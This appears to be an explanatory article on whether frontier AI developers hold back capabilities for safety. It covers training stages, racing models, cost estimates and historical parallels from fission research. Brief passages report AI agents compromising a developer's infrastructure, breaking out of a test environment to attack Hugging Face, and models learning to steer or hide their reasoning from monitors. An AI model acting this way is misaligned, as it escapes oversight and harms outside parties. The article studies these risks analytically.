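# Capability restraint by AI developers: do companies forgo methods that would make their models more capable?

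## What holding back a capability means and how to recognise it

Capability restraint is a developer's decision, for safety reasons, to make an AI model less capable than it could, or to delay making it more capable. The term applies mainly to frontier developers, the companies whose models are among the most capable of the day. The best known are OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and Google DeepMind. A developer can exercise restraint by not pursuing a line of research, by setting aside a method that works, or by postponing or shrinking a training run. Withholding a finished model from the public does not count as capability restraint, because the developer still has the model and can use it.

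Capability restraint became a central topic of debate in the AI industry in 2026. That September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), wrote in the essay *An Alien Mind* that he expected and hoped voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace. To judge whether a company has held something back, readers need to know roughly how models are made and which steps improve them.

### How developers make a frontier model

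The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, divides the development of an AI model into stages. Developers first collect text, images and other data from across the internet and clean it, including by removing duplicates and filtering out harmful material. Next comes pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text and other data. The model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple computing units joined by connections of varying strength. When a prediction is wrong, the training algorithm adjusts those strengths slightly. Developers repeat this over billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model, which has absorbed a great deal of information but does not yet behave like an assistant.

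Progress at this stage is usually measured by pretraining loss, often expressed as perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of text (lower is better). Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes it as a measure of how well a raw model compresses the information in text. Pretraining loss doesn't reflect anything done to the model afterwards.

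In post-training, developers train the base model further on selected examples and apply reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results on tasks. The reward may reflect human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, an automatic check of whether the answer is right. During this stage, models learn to solve science problems, write code and act as assistants. Developers then combine the model with other software, such as a chat window, web access and filters for harmful requests, and deploy the resulting system.

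Developers can deploy a model externally, to customers, or internally, to their own staff, and internal use has become substantial. By mid-August 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) were doing 3.1 days of work for every day of human work in OpenAI's research organisation, according to Jeremy Kahn's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026).

A chain of thought, one product of reinforcement learning, is the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers or acts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates it with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and stays dry until it drowns. A model without this ability answers "sugar cube" and then interprets each line to fit that answer. A reasoning model writes out what each line suggests, considers a pencil, coffee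 beans and a candle, and settles on the coffee bean. The extra text takes more computation but improves results, and it matters especially for safety because overseers can read it. Pachocki explains that OpenAI rewards the outcome of the reasoning and tries not to judge the reasoning itself, so that training gives the model no direct incentive to hide anything there. Some methods that raise performance reduce monitorability, which is how well an overseer can tell what a model is doing from its written reasoning and its actions.

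### Where the gains come from

Developers have four main ways to improve a model: more computing power, better algorithms, better data, and more reasoning when the model is used. Pachocki considers computing power the most important and sees new algorithms largely as discoveries made along the way by people who had the chips to make them. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish puts more weight on algorithms. In December 2026, he disclosed that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, less than outsiders had assumed, and that many recent gains came from algorithms, according to *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* on the Chinese technology site IT之家 (ITHome). The two accounts are compatible and can be combined using the notion of effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. A method that halves the computation needed for a given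 result doubles effective compute.

A developer that is behind can improve its models cheaply through distillation, in which a smaller "student" model learns from the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Researchers have produced highly capable models this way from as few as 1,000 examples. Because distillation needs a teacher, it helps developers catch up with the frontier but cannot by itself advance it.

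Much of the progress since 2024 comes from reasoning at the time of use and the reinforcement learning that teaches it. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. Figures published by Kaplan, and reported by IT之家 in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, show the effect of reasoning in individual models. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had nearly the same pretraining loss, about 0.904, and o3 stood at 0.902. On Anthropic's internal index of general capability, the three scored 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a clearly better loss, 0.876, but scored 137, below o1.

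A promise to hold back at one stage is therefore weak evidence of how capable the final model will be. A developer that stopped enlarging its base models in 2024 could have kept improving its products for another year or more through reinforcement learning alone.

### Four acts that look alike

A developer may decline to research a method at all. Then nobody, including the developer, learns whether the method works, so people can only guess how much capability the developer gave up.

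A developer may know a method and not use it, or use it less than it could. Shortly before OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, a press report revealed that the model's architecture let it do part of its reasoning without writing it out. OpenAI researchers responded that they had limited their use of the technique (Fortune, 2026).

A developer may also delay or limit a training run. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks in the summer of 2026 after finding that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

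Finally, a developer may finish a model but keep it from all or most of the public. The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI top scientist urges 'extreme caution' with pace of AI* that in early September 2026 Anthropic had still not released its Mythos model to the general public and OpenAI was restricting access to Astra, in both cases because the models were skilled at breaking into computer systems.

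Only the first three of these limit what the developer itself holds. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal version of Astra, a model it had not yet released, had solved ten major open problems in mathematics. Finding the solutions would have cost roughly $2,000 at the prices OpenAI charged for an earlier model. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes an OpenAI researcher as saying that the company could have let the model reason for much longer. OpenAI was already using Astra for research while the public had no access to it.

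Whether that difference matters depends on the danger. Withholding a model works well against criminals who would use it to attack a hospital, but it doesn't stop a model from causing harm from inside the company, as when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment in the summer of 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It also doesn't prevent recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors, which then do the same, because that process relies on internal use.

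### Five questions for any claim of restraint

A company's statement that it held something back can mean a great deal or almost nothing. Five questions separate the cases.

1. Did the developer know that the method worked? Small experiments or a rival's published results would be evidence. Without them, the developer gave up a hope. Even with them some doubt remains, since Pachocki describes OpenAI's large training runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise the company.
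2. How large was the gain? It could show up as effective compute, as a score on a test, or as months of lead over competitors.
3. Was safety the reason, and would the developer have made the same choice without it?
4. How long did the restraint hold? A pause of two weeks and a refusal of ten years are different things, and some promises end when a competitor moves.
5. What did it cost, and did rivals take the method up? If they did, the world got the capability anyway, perhaps a little later.

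How much a company gives up by holding back a model can be surprising, even when the company publishes numbers. In August 2026 OpenAI moved Astra into more secure computing environments after early signs of dangerous hacking ability. The chips assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the following week. But according to The Next Web, other models took up about 85% of what Astra lost, so the total amount of computing barely changed.

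### Why outsiders can rarely answer them

Such numbers are rare because developers treat their methods and resources as trade secrets. They usually keep even the amount of computation behind a model confidential. When Pachocki published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss in November 2026, he acknowledged that it gave competitors a clearer picture of the company's position (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

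Privileged access helps less than one might expect. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic and was free to state its main conclusions. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by acknowledging that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Much of the redacted evidence could also be plausibly interpreted in several ways, so publishing it would not have settled every question.

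A method that nobody uses is even harder to detect, because it appears in no product or benchmark score. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how much of their research AI performs, how well they oversee their AI agents, and how they divide their computing power. The last of these might reveal a paused training run, but none would reveal an idea that a company never pursued. A company that sincerely wants to keep a dangerous technique out of use also has good reason not to describe it, because competitors could then copy it. The known cases are therefore a skewed sample, limited to those that a developer chose to announce or that somebody leaked.

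When a decision to forgo a method becomes public, it usually has more than one possible explanation. The company may have wanted to avoid the cost, since a leading system takes hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, or the method may have produced weak results. If OpenAI had declared in 2025 that, for safety reasons, it would build no base model larger than GPT-4.5, the public evidence would have fitted that claim. But it would have fitted equally well a business judgement that reinforcement learning on a weaker base model gave more for the money, as o3's higher score suggests.

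Security and publicity motives also make restraint harder to recognise. In November 2026 Anthropic said that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (the effort to make models act as people intend). A hostile blog post, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, objects that nobody outside the company saw the original start date and that the announcement came eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading. But the post concedes that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk, and concludes that something was probably delayed. In the prospectus, Anthropic said the delay was to protect the model from theft, which benefits the company as the owner of a valuable asset as much as it benefits the public.

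It is easy to suspect a company's motives, but suspicion proves little by itself, because a warning can be both convenient for the company and correct. For example, Tom's Hardware, in *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities*, called the timing of Pachocki's warnings a little suspect because OpenAI was under pressure from cheaper competitors.

### A remark about mathematics

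An ordinary choice of priorities can easily look like restraint. In *An Alien Mind*, for example, Pachocki writes that OpenAI believes it could make its models better at mathematics research "with additional focus", but does not prioritise this "because of the urgency we feel about RSI and automated alignment research". RSI is recursive self-improvement, and automated alignment research means using AI to work out how to make AI safe.

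The Chinese outlet Xinzhiyuan gave a more dramatic account of this. It said that a little more computing power would have produced another leap in mathematics, and that OpenAI had stopped voluntarily, solely to save that computing power for automated alignment. The financial site 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn) carried the article as *RSI真的来了！OpenAI首席科学家：我们已造出异星心智，全人类都要刹车了*, and the portal 凤凰网 (Ifeng) republished it as *OpenAI首席科学家：我们已造出异星心智 全人类都要刹车了* (2026).

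The retelling changed Pachocki's statement in three ways. It replaced "additional focus", which might mean staff, data or training tasks, with a little more computing power. It changed not prioritising the work to stopping it. It also omitted recursive self-improvement, which Pachocki names first, and kept only the half of the explanation that concerns safety.

OpenAI did move resources from mathematics to alignment, and if it had moved them only there, the word restraint might fit. But later in the essay Pachocki writes that OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement because it sees no other way to remain at the frontier. By that account, the company chose one capability over another, partly for competitive reasons, and it chose the one that worries many safety researchers most. Mowshowitz (2026), in a commentary also titled *An Alien Mind*, quotes Pachocki's sentence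 and reads it the same way. He would have preferred AI that was better at mathematics or medicine and worse at improving itself.

The remark also falls short on most of the five questions. Pachocki doesn't name a method, say how large the gain would be or say how long the restraint would last. OpenAI also continued to produce work in mathematics and related fields. It later put 722 manuscripts on 400 problems online, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, defended the pace against complaints from overwhelmed academics, according to TechRadar's *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't slow science paper blitz*. Pachocki does promise restraint elsewhere in the essay, writing that OpenAI will "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed".

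## The case for restraint and the incentives against it

Pachocki's promise to withhold scaling is worth making only if restraint makes people safer. To keep it, OpenAI must be able to tolerate falling behind its competitors. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, considers both conditions in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026).

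### What the argument assumes

The case for restraint starts from the claim that developers can raise a model's capability faster than they can learn to check what it will do. Pachocki gives an example from his own company, OpenAI, which relies heavily on reading its models' chains of thought and whose evaluations show this becoming less reliable. Huxiu's *我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住* (2026) ("We must not let Silicon Valley's 'AI brake' talk frighten us"), a Chinese critique of his essay, summarises his reasons: models increasingly mix their reasoning with conversation and tool use, they are getting better at steering their reasoning, and stronger pretraining lets them reason well without writing anything down.

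Carlsmith says that at each stage, developers need enough time to make sure the systems they build next will not destroy humanity. He doesn't try to persuade readers who see no realistic path to that outcome. He writes for people who accept that such a path exists but still oppose slowing down. He says their position amounts to "our plan is to die" in the cases where survival requires restraint.

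The case for restraint also depends on the extra time being useful. Carlsmith thinks it would be, especially if AI systems do much of the alignment research, since human researchers are few and slow. The essay on Huxiu raises a serious objection, which it takes from Pachocki himself, that a slowdown would also slow safety work because two of the main safety techniques grew out of more capable models. These are reinforcement learning from human feedback and the reading of chains of thought, which became possible only with reasoning models. This is a good objection to stopping everything, but a weaker one to a developer that keeps its current model, postpones the next and studies what it already has. A company that stopped in 2023 would have had no reasoning models to study, but one that stopped at the end of 2024 would have had enough questions about o1 alone to fill several months.

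Delay does harm even if everyone cooperates, because people go on dying of things that a safe and very capable AI might prevent. Carlsmith puts the yearly death rate at 0.75% and the yearly risk of a non-AI catastrophe that ends civilisation at 0.1%. If safe superintelligence removed both, a year's delay would still be worthwhile if it cut the risk of an AI catastrophe by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He expects the early years of a pause to achieve that easily. Nick Bostrom, whose 2026 analysis he discusses, counts only the interests of people now alive, assumes a death rate of 2.5%, and supports a delay of a few years at most. In both calculations, how fast the risk falls matters more than how high it is, so even a 99% risk wouldn't justify waiting a year if a year of work couldn't reduce it.

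Forgoing some methods while pursuing others makes sense only if methods differ in how much danger they add for a given gain in capability. Carlsmith thinks they do, and warns against treating capability as a single line that ends in superintelligence. He cites Anthony Aguirre's proposal to give up systems that combine generality, autonomy and high capability and build more limited tools instead, though he expects this to sacrifice more of the benefits than Aguirre hopes. How much a developer loses by forgoing a method depends on whether a safer one offers a similar gain. If two methods each double effective compute and only one hides the model's reasoning, a developer can use the other and lose little, but without that alternative it would give up the whole gain.

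Carlsmith has more doubts about carrying out restraint than about the principle. A developer acting alone can "burn a lead", which means using its lead over competitors to work on safety, but this gives it only as many months as it is ahead. It can also drop out of the race, which leaves everyone else's models as dangerous as before. Restraint by many countries would allow more time, but algorithms, unlike data centres, are easy to hide. Using an older estimate that algorithms halve the computation needed for a given result every eight months, Carlsmith calculates that a rogue project with a tenth of a paused leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimated faster progress, about sixfold a year, which would shorten the two periods to 15 and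 31 months.

He also worries that any body strong enough to enforce restraint on everyone would hold dangerous power, and that democracies might lose ground to authoritarian states. He guesses that a large coalition could maintain restraint for at least a few years, but probably not for decades.

### A race between two developers

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which both players would be better off if both cooperated, but each does better by defecting whatever the other does. Whether AI developers are in one depends on the payoffs. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a mathematical model to show which payoffs matter.

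In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. Enmity ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

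Suppose two developers compete with *μ* and *e* both equal to 1, and neither knows its own capability or its rival's. If both take full precautions, each wins half the time and has an expected value of 0.5. If one cuts its safety level to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5%. Multiplying that by its 90% chance of avoiding disaster gives an expected value of about 0.54, so it gains from the cut. The rival has the same incentive, and both keep cutting until they reach 0.5, where each has an expected value of 0.25. A developer that then cut further to 0.4 would lower its expected value to 0.238, and one that returned to 0.6 would lower it to 0.243. Neither has a reason to change, so this is a Nash equilibrium. Each developer's expected value is now half what it would be if both took full precautions, and the race ends in disaster half the time.

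For any number of teams in the same state of ignorance, the equilibrium safety level is *μ*/(*en*), or full safety where that comes to more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With *μ* = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
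|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More enmity between teams raises the risk in every case. Adding teams usually raises it too, except when skill matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own skill. At *μ* = 5 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%, because only weak teams cut corners on safety and a weak team seldom beats four others.

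Knowledge has a less intuitive effect. A team that knows it is weak skimps on safety because it has no other way to win. When everyone can see the ranking, the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows, which is a safety level equal to the lead divided by *e*. A leader that is 0.3 ahead of a bitter rival therefore runs a 70% risk of disaster. Today's companies are closer to this last case than to not knowing how they rank, since public leaderboards rank their models within days of release.

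Knowing a rival's precautions has the opposite effect from knowing its strength. Suppose the two developers at full safety in the earlier example could see each other's safety level and match any cut before the race ends. If one cut to 0.9, both would end up at 0.9 and each would get 0.45 instead of 0.5, so neither makes the cut. But a rival's safety level is hard to observe. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), inspectors who watch for training runs above a certain size would have to cover more and more hardware as algorithms improve, because a given capability would need fewer chips each year.

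The result also changes if a disaster is clearly worse than losing. At *e* = 0.5, a developer that cuts its safety from 1 to 0.9 lowers its own expected value from 0.75 to 0.738, and two developers who know nothing about each other's strength both take full precautions. Carlsmith gives a similar example, drawing on Katja Grace's essay for AI Impacts, *Let's think about slowing down AI*, in which two countries could each build superintelligence. The chance of extinction is 50% if one's own side builds it first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither rushes.

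Carlsmith doesn't assign values to the surviving worlds, but some plausible values show how the game works. Suppose each country values a world it leads at 1, a world its rival leads at 0.5 and a shared world at 0.75, and each is equally likely to win if both rush. Against a rival that rushes, rushing is worth 0.35 and waiting 0.2. Against a rival that waits, rushing is worth 0.5 and waiting 0.675. Each country therefore does best by copying the other. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together. It is more hopeful than a prisoner's dilemma because a mutual slowdown, once reached, holds without enforcement.

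But it holds only if both sides believe in the danger. With these values, a country whose rival is waiting prefers to wait if it puts the risk from its own rush above 32.5%. A government that puts the risk at 5% rushes whatever its rival does. Much of the disagreement about restraint is therefore about the size of the risk, and better evidence could encourage restraint as much as a treaty could.

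The racing model has a single race with a single winner, but the lead in AI has changed hands many times. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported another change in November 2026. A developer can survive losing one round when another comes in a few months, which ought to make developers more careful than the table implies. This reason for care would disappear if a developer that pulled ahead could use recursive self-improvement to stay ahead for good.

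### The price of skipping one method

Researchers can estimate how much time a developer loses by forgoing a method. Ho and colleagues combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability scale, then measured how much less computation each year's algorithms needed to reach a given point on it. If the need falls sixfold a year, algorithms double effective compute every 12 × ln 2 / ln 6 = 4.6 months. A developer that gives up a method worth one doubling therefore needs about 4.6 months of other algorithmic progress to make up for it.

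That figure assumes that the developer's computing power stays the same, but companies keep adding chips, so they make up the loss sooner. On the scale of Ho and colleagues, doubling effective compute adds about 0.12 units, and the best models gain 0.55 units a year from all sources. A developer that added chips at the same rate as its rivals would trail them by only about two and a half months.

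| Gain forgone | Made up by better algorithms alone | Lag behind rivals if computing power grows as usual |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 2.7 months | 1.5 months |
| 2 times | 4.6 months | 2.5 months |
| 2.5 times | 6.1 months | 3.4 months |
| 8 times (three doublings) | 13.9 months | 7.6 months |

Moonshot's Kimi K3 model is a real example of the row for 2.5 times. The Chinese company says that the model, with two changes to its architecture, turns computation and data into capability about 2.5 times as efficiently as its predecessor, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K3, the world’s largest open-weight AI model*. If Moonshot had judged those changes unsafe and left them out, it would have fallen back by roughly three to six months.

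All these figures are rough. The sixfold annual rate is the middle of a range from no progress to fiftyfold a year. The range is that wide largely because Ho and colleagues had only three families of models from which to estimate how much extra computation helps. At the older estimate of threefold a year, one doubling takes 7.6 months of algorithmic work, and at fiftyfold it takes about two months. If AI speeds up algorithmic research, skipping a method will set a developer back fewer months, but the field will advance further in each month.

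Among the leading American companies, a delay of even a few months is enough to lose first place. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released flagship models between 9 and 18 November 2026 (TecAdmin, *November 2026 AI Models*, 2026). Later that month, Parekh's *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard* (2026) gave Anthropic's and OpenAI's models identical scores. A company that gave up a doubling while the others kept it would go from level with them to clearly behind.

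Chinese developers are further back. Epoch AI found that their models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. More recently, the UK's AI Security Institute put leading Chinese models four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. With a seven-month lead, an American developer could forgo one doubling and stay ahead of China, but perhaps not three.

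Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, set a tighter limit. The engineer Sebastian Raschka put the best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind the best closed models on 3 December 2026, according to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*. That falls between the two estimates for one doubling, so a company that skipped such a method might end up with a model no better than one its customers can run themselves. The gap varies by field and test. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap at six to seven months for cybersecurity. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones, perhaps because developers can prepare for questions they have seen.

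### The pressures, and what pushes back

The most obvious pressure is financial. In August 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told John Collison in *A Cheeky Pint with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* that even slight proposals for restraint had set "many trillions of dollars of capital" against him. He called a pause impossible and suggested accepting 9% economic growth instead of 10% as insurance against the dangers. Ten months later, according to Axios, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call for a coordinated way to pause. The financial stakes had grown by then, and Axios links about 40% of the American stock market's value to expectations about AI.

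Investors have priced in very rapid growth. Goldman Sachs, the lead bank on Anthropic's share sale, expected the company's revenue to rise from $53 billion in 2026 to $636 billion in 2030, or about 86% a year, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s giant IPO puts the heat on OpenAI*. OpenAI told investors that it was aiming for $446 billion in 2030. In *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, Pejic (2026) thinks OpenAI is caught in a "down-round trap". A down round is a sale of shares at a lower valuation than the last. A company in that position can't easily tell its backers that its next model will arrive late and be weaker than it could have been.

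Customers partly offset these incentives. A business that lets an AI agent into its email and code wants one that follows instructions and doesn't conceal mistakes, and it may pay extra for that. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the best example of a safety technique that also helps sell the product, because training a model to heed what people want also makes it a pleasant and useful assistant. But buyers reward what they notice. They notice at once when a model refuses a reasonable request, and they have no way to tell whether it could deceive its overseers inside the company. TecAdmin lists about 55% fewer safeguard blocks on legitimate requests among the improvements in Anthropic's latest flagship model.

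Legal liability also helps only partly. A developer that expects to pay for damage has reason to prevent it, but only up to the value of the company. Mint reported that Anthropic was aiming for a market value of $1.5 trillion. At that value, its shareholders could lose at most $1.5 trillion in a catastrophe that cost the world ten times as much. Liability therefore gives them too little reason to avoid the worst outcomes, which restraint is mainly meant to prevent.

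Employees can push a company toward restraint or away from it. Researchers who want to work on the most capable systems can leave a company that holds back, and they take with them a good idea of whatever it shelved. Rivals pay heavily for such people. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, notes that Meta hired Ruoming Pang from Apple with a package worth more than $200 million. But former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, now OpenAI's chief rival, and more than 1,200 employees of leading companies signed a 2026 petition for a way to slow development. Amodei uses reputation among researchers to put pressure on competitors. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down why they did so, and Fortune quotes him as saying that by the fifth time "the other company gets really sick of it". A reputation for caution can therefore attract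 talent as well as drive it away, which gives companies a reason to exaggerate how cautious they are.

Rivals may find a withheld method anyway. Moonshot has roughly 300 employees and far less computing power than the American leaders, but its Kimi K3 came close to their best models. Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, thought distillation alone could not explain the results, according to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*. If small teams can make such advances independently, a company that keeps a method to itself delays its spread by months. That delay is still valuable if the company uses it to work out how to make the method safe. Once a rival adopts the method, continued restraint can prevent only the danger from the company's own models, and the commercial cost continues.

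Competition between the United States and China has produced two contradictory objections to slowing AI development. American officials fear that a slowdown would give China the lead. After the release of Kimi K3, White House adviser David Sacks argued that the United States could not risk holding back development with excessive regulation, according to NDTV. An essay on Huxiu, first published on the WeChat account 底线思维, argues that those calling for a slowdown already have the most chips, the most capital and the most complete software. Slowing down would therefore preserve their lead and keep followers from ever catching up. The author calls this an "asymmetric brake" and expects safety standards and outside audits to become barriers to entry, as export controls did in the semiconductor industry.

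Each complaint applies to a different kind of slowdown. China gains if only American companies hold back, and the United States gains if every country freezes its computing power at its current level. Under a ceiling on capability, a follower can keep improving until it reaches the ceiling, so the leader's advantage shrinks. The Chinese objection is therefore strong against limits on chips but much weaker against a limit on what models can do. American officials would like a capability limit less for the same reason. The author advises making safety a competitive strength and opening models up so that outsiders can examine them. That would help with trust, but a developer that publishes its model can't withdraw it if a danger appears later.

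Antitrust law makes cooperation riskier but doesn't prevent a company from holding back on its own. Felstead considers a joint pause, in which developers agree to stop if their models cross certain safety thresholds, a useful form of collaboration. But agreements between rivals to produce less are suspect under competition law, and the chance of prosecution may deter even companies whose plans are lawful. Anthropic asked American regulators in 2024 to explain what they would permit, and Felstead proposes new legislation or official guidance to protect genuine safety work.

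AI companies may now face lawsuits over public statements alone. In September 2026, subscribers to several chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported. The suit doesn't show that such statements break the law, but it gives company lawyers a reason to discourage them. The US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about the issue in November, and most opposed a formal exemption for AI safety but welcomed guidance.

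Regulation could remove several of these pressures at once. If the law requires every developer in a country to hold back, none of them loses customers, staff or investors to a domestic rival, and they don't need to reach an agreement with each other. Carlsmith favours rules under which a company must convince a neutral body that its next step is safe, much as an aircraft maker must before an airliner carries passengers. He is fairly optimistic about this within one country, but it would do little about foreign competitors.

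### Does a pause only store up a later jump?

Critics of pauses often point to an "overhang". While developers pause training, chips get cheaper and researchers keep finding better algorithms. When the pause ends, the next model uses all these advances at once, and society has to adapt to one large jump in capability instead of several smaller ones. Carlsmith counts this among the ways restraint could do harm.

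Estimates by Ho and colleagues give a rough size for the leap. Suppose every developer stops training larger models for a year but continues its research, then spends as much on a training run as before. Better algorithms would add about 0.3 units of capability. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that computation per dollar grows by a factor of 1.3 each year, which would add another 0.04. The first model after the pause would therefore gain around 0.34 units in one step. Capability normally rises by 0.55 units a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, so it would still end up lower than it would have been without a pause.

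If developers keep buying chips throughout the year and switch them all on at the end, the leap could approach the full 0.55 units, and the pause would delay progress without lowering the level eventually reached. If they cut back on experiments, the leap would be smaller than 0.34 units, because researchers need computing power to find out which algorithms work. For that reason, Carlsmith expects algorithmic progress to slow during a pause. The objection is therefore strongest against a pause that stops only training and has a fixed end date. Carlsmith prefers restraint that continues at every stage and lets developers advance one step at a time as they show that each step is safe.

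A pause by one company would leave the public facing a much smaller jump in capabilities when it ended, because rivals would keep releasing models in the meantime. Holding back a single method would also lead to a small jump. If a developer set aside a technique worth one doubling and later adopted it all at once, its models would improve by about 0.12 units, a little over a fifth of the step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5.

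## Scientists who held back their own research: fission, recombinant DNA and mirror life

Like AI developers, scientists in other fields have considered holding back work they think dangerous. In 1939, physicists tried to keep results on nuclear fission from Nazi Germany. Biologists stopped certain experiments with spliced genes in 1974, and since 2024 several researchers have given up plans to build bacteria out of mirror-image molecules.

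### Fission, 1939 to 1940

In 1933 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had just fled to England, began thinking about a nuclear chain reaction. In such a reaction, a neutron breaks up a nucleus, which releases more neutrons that break up other nuclei. Two years later he proposed that physicists share dangerous results only with laboratories in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Leading British physicists responded coolly, the historian Spencer Weart writes in *Scientists with a secret* (1976). They correctly thought Szilard's mechanism was unworkable, and because he had patented it, they suspected he wanted money.

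At the end of 1938, chemists in Berlin found that neutrons split uranium. Whether uranium could sustain a chain reaction depended on how many neutrons each split released. The number is about 2.5, and on average at least one of them must split another nucleus to keep the reaction going. Szilard, by then in New York, asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on chain reactions secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!" He considered a chain reaction unlikely and thought the cautious course was to play the possibility down, while Szilard thought it was to assume that the reaction would work and prepare for it.

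On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris that physicists might need to stop publishing, and said he would cable if they agreed on anything. Fermi wrote to Joliot two days later but didn't mention secrecy. No cable came, and in March Joliot's group published its finding that fission releases neutrons. The Columbia physicists had found the same thing, and sent their papers to the *Physical Review* the day after German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller then talked a reluctant Fermi into asking the journal to delay printing them.

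Szilard's friends sent a plan to laboratories abroad at the end of March. Physicists would still submit papers to journals to establish who was first, but the journals would wait to print them until it seemed safe. Meanwhile, manuscripts would circulate among cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark. Two prominent British physicists agreed, as did a laboratory in Washington that was studying neutrons from uranium. Niels Bohr doubted that the plan would work but went along with it.

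Joliot refused, and Weart lists several reasons. Joliot disliked secrecy in science, and his group thought nuclear power stations were much closer than bombs and needed to publish first to attract money for them. The French also doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that, as far as they knew, came from two refugees loosely attached to Columbia. And they believed the secret was already out, because an American news service had wrongly reported that the Washington laboratory had made the same discovery. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's 1945 account of the bomb project, suggests instead that a letter in the *Physical Review* dissuaded Joliot. The French cable supports Weart's account, since it cites the news service.

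The French group's next paper, which estimated three to four neutrons per fission, appeared on 22 April. It convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility, and some of them alerted the British and German governments. Only the groups in Paris and at Columbia were doing this kind of experiment, so an agreement between the two would have been enough to delay the news.

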